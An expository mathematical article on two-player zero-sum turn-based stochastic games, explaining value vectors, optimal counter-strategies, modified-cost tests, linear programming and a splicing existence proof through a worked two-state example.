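# Optimal counter-strategies and optimal strategy profiles in two-player zero-sum turn-based stochastic games

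## The game, its strategies and its value vectors

A two-player zero-sum turn-based stochastic game is a mathematical model of a long contest between two opponents. At each step, the game is in one of finitely many states, each belonging to one of the players. The player who owns the current state chooses an action, which determines a cost and the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. The game is zero-sum because one player pays exactly what the other receives, and stochastic because the next state is random. Backgammon similarly combines alternating moves with dice, but it ends, whereas these games continue forever and give later costs less weight than earlier ones.

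When one player's strategy is fixed, an optimal counter-strategy is a reply by the other player that does at least as well as any other reply from every starting state. An optimal strategy profile is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that are optimal counter-strategies to each other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. Every game of this kind has an optimal profile, and all its optimal profiles give the same expected costs. *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* (Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick, 2010) credits this theorem to Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953), the paper that founded the subject. The definitions alone don't guarantee that an optimal counter-strategy or profile exists, since the best reply from one starting state might be a poor one from another.

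If one player has only a single action in every state they control, the game reduces to a Markov decision process, in which the other player faces only chance. Markov decision processes are a standard model in operations research and machine learning for long sequences of decisions under uncertainty.

### States, actions and costs

Hansen and colleagues define a game as a tuple G = (S₁, S₂, A, γ). S₁ is the set of states that player 1 controls, and S₂ is the set that player 2 controls. The two sets are disjoint and together make up the finite set S of all states. A is a finite set of actions, and the discount factor γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

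An action a has three parts:

- s(a), the one state in which its controller can play it;
- p(a), a probability distribution over the states, from which chance draws the next one;
- c(a), a real number, the cost.

Every state has at least one action, so play can always continue. Player 1 pays the cost of each action to player 2, whichever of them chose it. A negative cost means that player 2 pays player 1.

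Play starts in some state and never stops. If the players take the actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, the total discounted cost is

c(a₀) + γc(a₁) + γ²c(a₂) + …

Player 1 tries to minimize the expected value of this sum, and player 2 tries to maximize it. The sum is always finite because, if every cost has absolute value at most M, the absolute value of the sum is at most M + γM + γ²M + … = M/(1 − γ).

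A small game with γ = 1/2 will serve as the running example. It has two states, and each player controls one of them.

| State | Who moves | Action | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 1 | stay | 4 | state 1 |
| 1 | player 1 | leave | 1 | state 2 |
| 2 | player 2 | hold | 3 | state 2 |
| 2 | player 2 | gamble | 3 | state 1 or state 2, with probability 1/2 each |

In state 1, player 1 can pay 4 and stay there, or pay 1 and move to state 2, where player 2 chooses between holding and gambling. Both of player 2's actions have the same cost. Holding keeps the game in state 2 forever, while gambling returns it to state 1 with probability 1/2.

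### Shapley's game and the chance of stopping

*Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes Shapley's model as the first general dynamic model of a game. Both players choose an action simultaneously in every state, and their pair of choices determines the payment and the probabilities of the next state. Turn-based games are the special case in which at most one player has more than one action in each state (Raghavan, *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*). *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) applies the same restriction to games with any number of players, where everyone except the controller of a state has a single action there. Much of this literature calls such games "perfect information" games and often has player 1 receive the payments, which only swaps the two players' roles.

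In Shapley's 1953 model, the game ended with positive probability after every step, and payments were added up without discounting. In *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, Kalogiannis (2021) gives a bound that shows the expected total is finite. If no payment exceeds M in size and the game stops with probability at least s at every step, the expected total is at most M/s. This is the earlier bound M/(1 − γ) with s in place of 1 − γ.

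Discounting costs by a factor γ per step gives the same expected total as leaving them undiscounted and ending the game with probability 1 − γ after every action. The action at step k, counting from 0, happens only if the game has continued k times, which has probability γᵏ. Its expected cost is therefore γᵏ times what it would be in a game that never ends, and summing over all steps gives the discounted total. *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* (2012) credits Shapley with this observation.

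A discount factor can stand for impatience or for the chance that there will be a next step; *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) mentions both. Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, adds a financial version of the first reading, in which an interest rate of α per step corresponds to a discount factor of 1/(1 + α). In the running example, γ = 1/2 would be an interest rate of 100 per cent, which is harder to picture than a coin toss that ends play with probability 1/2 after each action. With the coin, a game lasts two actions on average, and a player who pays 4 every time should expect to pay 8 in total.

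Shapley's version is a little more general, because the chance of stopping can vary with the state and the actions, but theorems about one constant discount factor still cover it. Let γ(a) be the probability that play continues after action a, and let λ be the largest of these numbers, which is below 1 because there are finitely many actions. The equivalent discounted game discounts every step by λ and adds what *Policy iteration for perfect information stochastic mean payoff games* (2013) calls a "cemetery" state, where every later cost is zero. After action a, play moves to the cemetery with probability 1 − γ(a)/λ and otherwise carries on as before, so the future has weight λ × γ(a)/λ = γ(a). For instance, if "stay" stops the game with probability 1/2 and "leave" stops it with probability 3/4, then λ is 1/2 and "leave" leads to the cemetery with probability 1/2.

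### Positional strategies and profiles

A positional strategy for a player fixes one action for each state that player controls, and the player takes that action every time play reaches the state. In the example, player 1 has two positional strategies, "stay" and "leave", and player 2 has two, "hold" and "gamble".

In general, Neyman explains in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, a strategy is a rule that takes the whole history of play so far and returns a probability for each available action. Vrieze sorts strategies by how much of the history they use. A Markov strategy uses only the current state and the time, such as "stay for the first two steps, then leave whenever possible". A stationary strategy ignores the time but may still randomise, such as "in state 1, leave with probability 1/2". A positional strategy, which Vrieze calls pure stationary, is a stationary strategy that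 does not randomise. "Leave, but if player 2 ever gambles, stay from then on" is neither Markov nor stationary, because the current state and the time are not enough to determine whether player 2 has gambled.

Even this small game has infinitely many strategies with memory. The number of positional strategies is finite but grows quickly. For example, a player who controls ten states with three actions in each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 positional strategies. Hansen and colleagues consider only positional strategies, and neither player does worse under this restriction. Raghavan recalls that Shapley showed stationary strategies are enough for optimal play in discounted games, and *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) notes that for turn-based games Shapley's proof gives strategies without randomness.

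A strategy profile π = (π₁, π₂) is a pair of positional strategies, one for each player. Since every state belongs to one of the players, a profile specifies exactly one action in each state. The example has four profiles: (stay, hold), (stay, gamble), (leave, hold) and (leave, gamble).

### From a profile to its value vector

Once both players have fixed positional strategies, the next state depends only on the current state and chance, so the game becomes a Markov chain with a cost at each state. The matrix Pπ and the vector cπ describe this chain completely. Row i of Pπ holds the next-state probabilities of the action that the profile π picks in state i, and entry i of cπ is the cost of that action. For the profile (leave, gamble), the rows of Pπ are (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), and cπ = (1, 3).

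The value vector vπ has one entry for each starting state: the expected total discounted cost when play begins there and both players stick to π. To find it, start with where play will be after k steps. The probability of being in state j after k steps, having started in state i, is the entry in row i and column j of the matrix power Pπᵏ. This is true for one step by definition. For k steps, play must be in some state l after k − 1 steps and then move from l to j, and adding up over all possible l is exactly what multiplying by Pπ once more does. The expected cost at step k, from each starting state, is therefore the vector Pπᵏcπ, and

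vπ = cπ + γPπcπ + γ²Pπ²cπ + …

For (leave, gamble) from state 1, the first four terms are 1, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3125. They add up to about 3.31, and later terms add smaller and smaller amounts.

Nobody has to add up the series. Everything after its first term is γPπ times the whole series, so

vπ = cπ + γPπvπ.

The value of a state is the cost incurred there plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state. Together the equations are (I − γPπ)vπ = cπ, where I is the identity matrix, and they have exactly one solution if I − γPπ is invertible.

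It always does. Neyman proves this by multiplying I − γPπ by the first K + 1 terms of the series I + γPπ + γ²Pπ² + …. Nearly everything cancels, and what remains is I − γᴷ⁺¹Pπᴷ⁺¹. The entries of Pπᴷ⁺¹ are probabilities, so they never exceed 1, while γᴷ⁺¹ shrinks to zero as K grows. In the limit the product is I. The infinite series is therefore the inverse, and

vπ = (I − γPπ)⁻¹cπ.

With two states the equations are short enough to solve by hand. Write v(1) and v(2) for the two entries of the value vector.

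Under (stay, hold), each state leads back to itself, so v(1) = 4 + ½v(1) and v(2) = 3 + ½v(2). Hence v(1) = 8 and v(2) = 6.

Under (stay, gamble), state 1 still has value 8. Play moves from state 2 to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, so v(2) = 3 + ½(½ × 8 + ½v(2)) = 5 + ¼v(2), which gives v(2) = 20/3.

Under (leave, hold) state 2 is worth 6 again, and v(1) = 1 + ½ × 6 = 4.

Under (leave, gamble) each entry depends on the other, with v(1) = 1 + ½v(2) and v(2) = 3 + ¼v(1) + ¼v(2). The second equation simplifies to v(2) = 4 + v(1)/3. Substituting this into the first gives v(1) = 3 + v(1)/6, so v(1) = 3.6 and v(2) = 5.2.

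| | player 2 holds | player 2 gambles |
|---|---|---|
| **player 1 stays** | (8, 6) | (8, 20/3) |
| **player 1 leaves** | (4, 6) | (3.6, 5.2) |

The cost from state 2 is 6 if player 2 does not gamble. Gambling raises it to 20/3 if player 1 stays in state 1 and lowers it to 5.2 if player 1 leaves, so whether player 2 should gamble depends on player 1's choice.

For (leave, gamble), the inverse matrix has rows (1.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 1.6). The entry in row i and column j is the expected number of visits to state j when play starts in state i, with a visit at step k counted as γᵏ. Each row adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 2, the average length of the game in the coin-flipping version. Multiplying the matrix by the cost vector gives the values, so the first state's value is 1.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6.

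The entries of this matrix are nonnegative because each is a sum of probabilities with positive weights. The diagonal entries are at least 1 because a game that starts in a state visits that state at least once. Raising the cost of an action that the profile uses therefore never lowers the value of any state, and it raises the value of the action's own state by at least the increase in cost. If gambling cost 4 instead of 3, the value vector for (leave, gamble) would increase by 0.8 in state 1 and by 1.6 in state 2.

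Neyman shows that the formula also works for stationary strategies that randomise, once each row of Pπ and each entry of cπ is an average over the actions the player might take. Suppose player 1 leaves with probability 1/2 at every visit to state 1, and player 2 holds. The average cost in state 1 is 2.5, so v(1) = 2.5 + ½(½v(1) + ½ × 6), which gives v(1) = 16/3, or about 5.33. This is lower than 6, the midpoint between always staying (8) and always leaving (4), because a player who stays once may still leave at the next visit. For a strategy with memory, the calculation must also track the memory, since the state alone no longer determines how the player chooses. For example, "stay once, then leave" against "hold" costs 4 + ½ × 4 = 6 from state 1.

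Published values sometimes look different because many authors, including Neyman and Renault (2019) in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, multiply the total by 1 − γ. The vector (8, 6) then becomes (4, 3), which is the cost per step in each state. The scaled version also has a stopping interpretation, given in *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games*, in which the only payment is the one due when the game stops. Scaling multiplies every entry by the same positive number, so it never changes which of two profiles has the lower cost.

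### Comparing value vectors

For two value vectors u and v, u ≤ v means that each entry of u is at most the corresponding entry of v. Hansen and colleagues write u < v when u ≤ v and u ≠ v, so (4, 6) < (8, 6) even though the second entries are equal. If u is lower than v in one entry and higher in another, neither u ≤ v nor v ≤ u holds, and the vectors are incomparable.

The four vectors of the example happen to form a chain:

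(3.6, 5.2) < (4, 6) < (8, 6) < (8, 20/3).

This does not always happen. If the cost of "hold" is 2 instead of 3, (stay, hold) has the value vector (8, 4), while (leave, gamble) still has (3.6, 5.2). Player 1 then prefers (leave, gamble) if play starts in state 1 and (stay, hold) if it starts in state 2. Averaging over the starting states would rank the two, but the ranking would depend on the weights. The average for (stay, hold) is lower only if state 1 has weight less than 3/14.

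## Optimal counter-strategies for each player

Suppose player 1 knows which positional strategy player 2 has chosen. Since value vectors can be incomparable, the lowest-cost reply needs an exact definition, and Hansen and colleagues define the optimal counter-strategy for each player.

- A strategy π₁ of player 1 is an optimal counter-strategy against π₂ if v(π₁, π₂) ≤ v(π₁′, π₂) for every strategy π₁′ of player 1.
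- A strategy π₂ of player 2 is an optimal counter-strategy against π₁ if v(π₁, π₂) ≥ v(π₁, π₂′) for every strategy π₂′ of player 2.

Here v(π₁, π₂) is the value vector of the profile (π₁, π₂), so each inequality must hold from every starting state. Hansen and colleagues prove that an optimal counter-strategy always exists.

In the running example, player 2's optimal counter-strategy is to gamble against "stay", which gives (8, 20/3) instead of (8, 6), and to hold against "leave", which gives (4, 6) instead of (3.6, 5.2). Gambling sometimes sends the game back to state 1, which helps player 2 if player 1 then pays 4 at every step, but not if player 1 pays 1 and leaves.

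Player 1's best reply is the same against "hold" and "gamble". Leaving gives (4, 6) instead of (8, 6) against "hold", and (3.6, 5.2) instead of (8, 20/3) against "gamble".

### The decision problem a fixed opponent leaves behind

Listing all the replies works for two states but not for many. When π₂ is fixed, player 2 has no decisions left to make, so player 1 faces a Markov decision process. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) constructs this process by keeping all the states of the game and, in each of player 2's states, only the action that π₂ chooses. Player 2's states then behave like chance events. Deleting the actions that π₁ does not use gives the corresponding problem for player 2's reply to π₁. Player 2 wants high costs, so reversing the sign of every cost turns this into a minimisation problem too.

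The construction also covers an opponent who randomises without memory. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) averages the payoffs and transition probabilities over the opponent's random choice. In a turn-based game, this leaves a single action in each of the opponent's states, with the averaged payoff and transition probabilities.

In a Markov decision process, the best achievable values satisfy an optimality equation. Write p(a)·v for the expected value of the next state after action a, which is the average of the entries of v weighted by the probabilities in p(a). When player 1 replies to π₂, the equation is

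v(i) = min [c(a) + γ p(a)·v] over all actions a in state i, if player 1 controls i,

v(i) = c(a) + γ p(a)·v for the action a that π₂ chooses in state i, if player 2 controls i.

For player 2's reply to π₁, the second line takes a maximum over player 2's actions and the first line uses only π₁'s action.

If player 2 gambles in the example, the equation becomes

v(1) = min [4 + ½v(1), 1 + ½v(2)] and v(2) = 3 + ¼v(1) + ¼v(2).

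The minimum makes this system of equations nonlinear, but each candidate reply is easy to check. Leaving has the values (3.6, 5.2), so the two terms inside the minimum are 5.8 and 3.6. The smaller is 3.6, which equals v(1), as the equation requires. Staying has the values (8, 20/3), so the terms are 8 and about 4.33. The minimum is about 4.33, but v(1) is 8, so these values do not solve the equation.

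### Modified cost and the test for a best reply

The modified cost of an action shows how much one deviation changes the total. For a profile π and any action a, whether or not π uses it, define

rπ(a) = c(a) + γ p(a)·vπ − vπ(s(a)).

The first two terms are the expected total cost of playing a once and then following π, and the last term is the expected total cost of following π from the start. An action that π itself uses has modified cost zero, because for those actions the definition restates the equation for vπ. A negative modified cost is good for player 1, and a positive one is good for player 2.

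Mei (2026), in *Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial*, calls this quantity the "reduced cost", the term from linear programming. Post and Ye (2012), in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, maximise rewards and call it the "gain".

At the profile (leave, hold), the value vector is (4, 6). The modified cost of "stay" is 4 + ½ × 4 − 4 = 2, and that of "gamble" is 3 + ½ × (½ × 4 + ½ × 6) − 6 = −0.5. The modified cost of "stay" matches the earlier calculation that staying once and then leaving costs 6 from state 1, which is 2 more than leaving at once. A player who stays forever incurs this extra 2 at every step. With discounting, the extra costs add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, the difference between the cost of staying forever (8) and that of leaving at once (4).

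The same reasoning works for any two profiles. Let π and π′ be profiles, and let r be the vector whose entry i is the modified cost, measured under π, of the action that π′ uses in state i. Then

vπ′ − vπ = (I − γPπ′)⁻¹ r.

To prove this, we collect the modified costs of all the actions of π′ into the vector r = cπ′ + γPπ′vπ − vπ = cπ′ − (I − γPπ′)vπ. Multiplying by the inverse of I − γPπ′ gives vπ′ − vπ. The difference between the values of the two profiles is therefore the expected discounted sum of the modified costs incurred under π′. For the change from (leave, hold) to (leave, gamble), r is (0, −0.5) and the inverse matrix has rows (1.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 1.6). Their product is (−0.4, −0.8), which equals the difference in values, (3.6, 5.2) − (4, 6).

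The identity gives a simple test, which Jia, Wen and Ye (2019) state separately for each player in *Toward Solving 2-TBSG Efficiently*. When player 1 minimises, the test is as follows.

- π₁ is an optimal counter-strategy against π₂ if and only if every action of player 1 has a modified cost of at least 0 under (π₁, π₂).
- π₂ is an optimal counter-strategy against π₁ if and only if every action of player 2 has a modified cost of at most 0 under (π₁, π₂).

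Suppose first that none of player 1's actions has a negative modified cost, and let π₁′ be any other reply to π₂. In the profile (π₁′, π₂), player 1's actions have modified costs of at least 0, and player 2's have modified costs of exactly 0 because player 2 still uses the actions in π₂. So r ≥ 0. Since the inverse matrix has no negative entries, v(π₁′, π₂) − v(π₁, π₂) is at least 0 in every state, and π₁ is optimal against π₂.

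Suppose that some action a in state i has a negative modified cost. If player 1 switches to a in state i and changes nothing else, r has a single nonzero entry, which is negative. The diagonal entries of the inverse are at least 1, so the value of state i falls by at least the absolute value of that modified cost, and no other value rises. The old strategy was therefore not optimal. The proof for player 2 is the same with the signs reversed.

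These are the modified costs of the unused actions in the example.

| Profile | Player 1's unused action | Player 2's unused action |
|---|---|---|
| (stay, hold) | leave: −4 | gamble: 0.5 |
| (stay, gamble) | leave: −11/3 | hold: −1/3 |
| (leave, hold) | stay: 2 | gamble: −0.5 |
| (leave, gamble) | stay: 2.2 | hold: 0.4 |

Player 1 passes the test in the last two rows, where player 1 leaves. Player 2 passes in the second and third rows, where player 2 gambles against "stay" and holds against "leave", as found earlier.

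For the earlier player with ten states and three actions in each, testing one of the 59,049 positional strategies requires only one value vector and the modified costs of the 20 unused actions. If a strategy fails the test, switching to an action that caused the failure improves it. Strategy iteration repeats such switches until none is left.

The test is equivalent to the optimality equation. Player 1's actions all have modified costs of at least 0 exactly when, in each of player 1's states i, no action a makes c(a) + γ p(a)·vπ smaller than vπ(i). The action in use at i makes the two equal, so vπ(i) is then the minimum over the actions at i, as the equation requires.

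### The linear programme

An optimal counter-strategy can also come from a linear programme, which maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) credits the formulation to d'Epenoux (1963). When player 1 replies to π₂, it is

maximise the sum of v(i) over all states i,

subject to v(i) ≤ c(a) + γ p(a)·v for every state i and every action a that remains there once player 2's strategy is fixed.

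Player 1 wants low costs but maximises the sum of the entries of v, because the constraints force v to be at most the value vector of every reply to π₂. Let v satisfy the constraints, and let π′ be the profile made up of π₂ and any reply. The constraints for the actions of π′ give (I − γPπ′)v ≤ cπ′. The inverse of I − γPπ′ has no negative entries, so multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality and gives v ≤ vπ′. The value vector of an optimal counter-strategy also satisfies the constraints, because they require exactly that all of player 1's modified costs be at least 0. It is therefore the largest vector that satisfies them in every entry, so maximising the sum finds it. Any other positive weights on the states would give the same answer.

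If player 2 gambles, the constraints in the example simplify to v(1) ≤ 8, v(1) ≤ 1 + ½v(2) and v(2) ≤ 4 + ⅓v(1). The sum v(1) + v(2) is largest at (3.6, 5.2), where it equals 8.8. There the constraints for "leave" and "gamble" hold with equality and the constraint for "stay" does not, so player 1's best reply is to leave. For player 2's best reply, the inequalities are reversed and the programme minimises the sum.

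Every linear programme has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. The variables of the dual measure how often each action occurs. Post and Ye picture one unit of mass starting in every state and moving through the Markov chain, shrinking by the factor γ at each step. The total mass that passes through action a is its flux x(a). For player 1, the dual programme is

minimise the sum of c(a)x(a) over all remaining actions a,

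subject to x(a) ≥ 0 for every action and, in every state i, total flux through the actions of i = 1 + γ × (flux arriving in i from all actions).

The 1 in the constraint is the unit that starts in state i. In the example, if player 2 gambles, replying with "leave" gives a flux of 1.6 through "leave" and 2.4 through "gamble", so the total cost is 1.6 × 1 + 2.4 × 3 = 8.8, as before. Replying with "stay" gives a flux of 8/3 through "stay" and 4/3 through "gamble", for a total cost of about 14.67.

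With N states and M actions in each, the first programme has N variables and NM constraints, while the dual has NM variables and N constraints. Post and Ye prove that the corners of the dual's feasible region correspond one to one to the positional strategies. An algorithm that moves from corner to corner therefore moves from one positional strategy to another.

### Several optimal replies, one value vector

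An optimal counter-strategy need not be unique. Suppose gambling in the example costs 3.5 instead of 3. Then the modified cost of "gamble" at (leave, hold) is 0, and (leave, gamble) and (leave, hold) have the same value vector, (4, 6). Both of player 2's strategies are therefore optimal against "leave".

All of player 1's optimal counter-strategies to π₂ have the same value vector. If π₁ and π₁′ are both optimal against π₂, the definition gives v(π₁, π₂) ≤ v(π₁′, π₂) and v(π₁′, π₂) ≤ v(π₁, π₂), so the two are equal. Jia and colleagues include this fact in their existence theorem. The value of player 1's optimal counter-strategy to π₂ is therefore well defined, even when there are several such strategies.

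Let π₁ be any optimal counter-strategy to π₂. The optimal counter-strategies to π₂ are exactly the strategies that use only actions with modified cost 0 under (π₁, π₂). A strategy that uses only these actions has r = 0 and therefore the same value vector as π₁, while one that uses an action with positive modified cost does worse in that action's state. The player can choose among tied actions independently in each state, so a player with two tied actions in each of ten states has at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 optimal counter-strategies.

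Replies that are equally good against one opposing strategy may not be equally good against another. With gambling at 3.5, if player 1 stays, it concedes 6 from state 2 when player 2 holds and 22/3 when player 2 gambles.

### Best from one state, or best in the worst case

A reply can be best from one starting state without being an optimal counter-strategy. If player 2 holds, a game that starts in state 2 never reaches state 1, so player 1 pays 6 whatever their strategy. "Stay" is then as good as "leave" from state 2, but from state 1 player 1 pays 8 with "stay" and 4 with "leave".

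*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls a strategy optimal if it is best for one given distribution over starting states, and uniformly optimal if it is best for all such distributions at once. It compares uniform optimality with subgame perfect equilibrium, which comes from game trees and requires good play even at positions the game never reaches. Optimal and uniformly optimal strategies are the same if every state has a positive chance of being the starting state. A uniformly optimal counter-strategy does at least as well as any other from every state, so another counter-strategy can match its average value over starting states only by doing equally well from each state that has a positive chance of being the starting state.

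An optimal counter-strategy does not always have the best guarantee. The guarantee of a strategy is the value vector that results when the opponent answers it with an optimal counter-strategy. Player 1's best answer is to leave whether player 2 holds or gambles, so "hold" guarantees player 2 (4, 6) and "gamble" guarantees only (3.6, 5.2). "Hold" therefore has the better guarantee, although "gamble" is the optimal counter-strategy against "stay".

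### Opponents with memory

The definition compares a reply only with other positional replies. This restriction doesn't matter against a positional opponent, because Neyman proves that some positional reply does at least as well as every strategy, with or without memory, from every state. The result depends on the opponent being memoryless.

Suppose that player 1 stays at steps 0, 1 and 2 and leaves whenever possible after that. The game starts in state 2, and player 2 knows player 1's plan. From step 3 onward, player 2 should hold, and states 1 and 2 are worth 4 and 6 respectively. Working backwards, state 1 is worth 4 + ½ × 4 = 6 at step 2 and 4 + ½ × 6 = 7 at step 1. State 2 is worth 6 at both steps, since gambling there does no better than holding. At step 0, however, gambling in state 2 is worth 3 + ½ × (½ × 7 + ½ × 6) = 6.25, while holding is worth 6.

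Player 2's best reply is to gamble once and then hold. No positional strategy can do this, because it must choose the same action every time the game is in state 2. Always holding gives 6, and always gambling gives about 6.16.

A Markov decision process still describes player 2's problem if each state also records what player 1 remembers. Here player 1 remembers the number of steps so far, counted as 0, 1, 2, or 3 and more, so the two states become eight. A positional strategy on the eight states is a strategy with memory on the original two. Zhu and Lin prove more generally that if the opponents' choices depend only on the current state and the last K steps, some best reply also needs no more than the last K steps and no randomisation. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves a similar result for repeated games, where the players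 face the same choices in every round and the only states come from the opponents' memory. The reply it constructs is optimal even among strategies with unlimited memory.

An opponent who picks a positional strategy at random before the game starts is harder to answer. Suppose that player 1 secretly picks "stay" with probability 3/4 or "leave" with probability 1/4, and then never changes. Player 2 doesn't know which one player 1 picked until the game reaches state 1. Starting in state 2, player 2 should gamble until the game reaches state 1. If player 1 then leaves, player 2 should hold from then on, and if player 1 stays, the game never returns to state 2. This reply is worth 19/3, or about 6.33. Always gambling is worth 6.3 and always holding is worth 6, so player 2 again needs memory.

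This differs from facing an opponent who leaves with probability 1/4 at every visit, whose earlier moves would reveal nothing about the later ones. Zhu and Lin show that finding the best reply to an opponent who has drawn one of several strategies in advance amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker cannot see part of the state, here the strategy the opponent drew. In the example, player 2 learns that strategy from a single move. In general, every move may reveal a little more about it, and no fixed length of memory is always enough for a best reply.

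## Why one reply can be best from every starting state

Hansen and colleagues note that an optimal counter-strategy does not obviously exist, because the definition compares vectors. A finite set of vectors need not contain one that is smallest in every component. If player 1 had only two replies, with the value vectors (8, 6) and (4, 7), each starting state would have a best reply, but neither reply would be best from both states, so there would be no optimal counter-strategy.

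In a turn-based stochastic game, the replying player never has to accept a worse value from one starting state to get a better value from another. Whenever two replies have the value vectors (8, 6) and (4, 7), for example, some other reply has a value vector that is at most (4, 6) in both entries.

### Two states with one shared choice

A small change to the rules can leave no single reply that is best from every starting state. Suppose player 1 controls two states, and each state leads back to itself whatever player 1 does. Action L costs 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while action R costs 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. With γ = 1/2, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to a discounted total of 2.

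Now suppose that player 1 must use the same action in both states, perhaps because they look identical. Always playing L gives (0, 2) and always playing R gives (2, 0), so neither strategy is best from both states.

Randomising doesn't help, because if player 1 plays L with probability x at every step, the value vector is (2(1 − x), 2x), and lowering one entry raises the other by the same amount. Memory helps only a little. A player who sees the costs can play L once and switch to R if L cost 1, which gives (0, 1). Starting with R and switching to L if R cost 1 gives (1, 0). These vectors are still incomparable, because the total from state 1 is 0 only if the first action is L, and the total from state 2 is 0 only if the first action is R.

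If player 1 can choose separately in each state, playing L in state 1 and R in state 2 gives (0, 0), which is best from both starting states.

### Splicing two replies

Because player 1 chooses an action separately in each state, any two replies can be combined into one that is at least as good as both from every starting state. Fix player 2's positional strategy π₂, and let σ and τ be two replies of player 1 with value vectors u and w. In each state i that player 1 controls, the combined reply ρ uses σ's action if u(i) ≤ w(i) and τ's action otherwise. Let m(i) be the smaller of u(i) and w(i) for every state i. We will show that the value of (ρ, π₂) from each state i is at most m(i).

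Replacing σ's action with τ's doesn't hurt, because ρ does this only in states where τ does better than σ. This needs a proof, since σ may do well from state i only because of the actions it takes later in those states. The proof works one step at a time.

- Suppose ρ uses σ's action a in state i. The equation for σ's value vector is u(i) = c(a) + γ p(a)·u. Since m ≤ u, replacing u by m on the right cannot increase it, so c(a) + γ p(a)·m ≤ u(i) = m(i).
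- If ρ uses τ's action in state i, the same argument works with w in place of u.
- If player 2 controls state i, the action a that π₂ chooses there is the same against both replies. Then c(a) + γ p(a)·m is at most u(i) and at most w(i), so it is at most m(i).

The three cases together give cπ + γPπm ≤ m, where π is the profile (ρ, π₂). Equivalently, cπ ≤ (I − γPπ)m. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of I − γPπ preserves the inequality, as in the linear programme, so vπ ≤ m.

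For example, suppose player 1 controls both states of a game with γ = 1/2. In state 1, player 1 can stay at a cost of 4 or move to state 2 at a cost of 0.5. In state 2, player 1 can stay at a cost of 3 or return to state 1 at a cost of 5.

| Reply | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| stay, hold | 8 | 6 |
| leave, return | 4 | 7 |
| leave, hold | 3.5 | 6 |
| stay, return | 8 | 9 |

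The first two replies have value vectors (8, 6) and (4, 7), so neither is better from both states. Splicing "leave" from the second reply with "hold" from the first gives (3.5, 6). This is better than (4, 6), the smaller value in each state, because leaving now leads to a state worth 6 instead of 7.

Player 1 has an optimal counter-strategy because there are only finitely many positional replies. We can splice the first two, splice the result with the third, and continue through the list. Each spliced reply is at least as good as the two it came from, so the last one is at least as good as every reply on the list. The proof for player 2 uses the larger of the two values in each state and reverses the inequalities. This proves existence but is not a practical method, since a player with 59,049 positional strategies would need 59,048 splices.

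Hansen and colleagues instead derive the existence of optimal counter-strategies from Shapley's theorem about optimal profiles. Splicing doesn't need that theorem.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that player 1 can choose the action in each state independently of the actions in other states, because otherwise the spliced reply might not be allowed. In the example with one shared choice, splicing "always L" and "always R" gives L in state 1 and R in state 2, which is not allowed.

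It also assumes that costs add up over time. The proof summarises everything that happens after an action by one number for each possible next state, and this number does not depend on how much player 1 has already paid. If player 1 has a different goal, the past can matter. Suppose γ = 1/2 and player 1 wants to minimise the probability that the total discounted cost exceeds 4. State 1 has a single action, which costs 3 and leads to state 2. In state 2 there are two actions:

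- "safe" costs 3, and there are no costs after it;
- "risky" costs nothing, but with probability 1/2 there is one more cost of 12 at the next step.

If the game starts in state 2, "safe" gives a total of 3, which is below 4, while "risky" gives 6 half the time. If the game starts in state 1, "safe" gives 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5, which is above 4, while "risky" gives either 3 or 3 + ¼ × 12 = 6, so it exceeds 4 only half the time. The better action in state 2 therefore depends on where the game started, and no positional strategy is best from both states.

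### Why memory and randomness don't help

The splicing argument compares only positional replies, but by the earlier result, neither memory nor randomness helps against a positional opponent. Neyman credits this result to the statistician David Blackwell. Its proof follows the game for n steps and shows that the error shrinks like γⁿ.

Let π₁ be a reply that passes the modified-cost test against π₂, and let v be the value vector of (π₁, π₂). By the test, c(a) + γ p(a)·v ≥ v(i) for every action a that player 1 has in state i. In player 2's states, the two sides are equal for the action that π₂ chooses.

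Now let player 1 use any strategy, which may depend on the whole history and on coin tosses. Let Cₖ be the cost at step k, and let Vₖ be the entry of v for the state at step k. Whatever the history, the expected value of Cₖ + γVₖ₊₁ is at least Vₖ, because it is an average of numbers that are each at least Vₖ. Averaging over all histories gives

E[Cₖ] + γE[Vₖ₊₁] ≥ E[Vₖ].

Multiply this by γᵏ and add up the inequalities for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1. All the value terms cancel except the first and the last, which leaves

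E[C₀ + γC₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Cₙ₋₁] ≥ V₀ − γⁿE[Vₙ].

If no cost exceeds M in absolute value, Vₙ is at most M/(1 − γ) in absolute value. The costs from step n onwards change the total by at most γⁿM/(1 − γ), so the expected total cost is at least V₀ − 2γⁿM/(1 − γ). This holds for every n, and γⁿ shrinks to zero, so the expected total cost is at least V₀, which is what π₁ achieves from the same state.

In the running example, the largest cost is 4, so the error is 16γⁿ. That is about 0.016 after 10 steps and about 0.000015 after 20.

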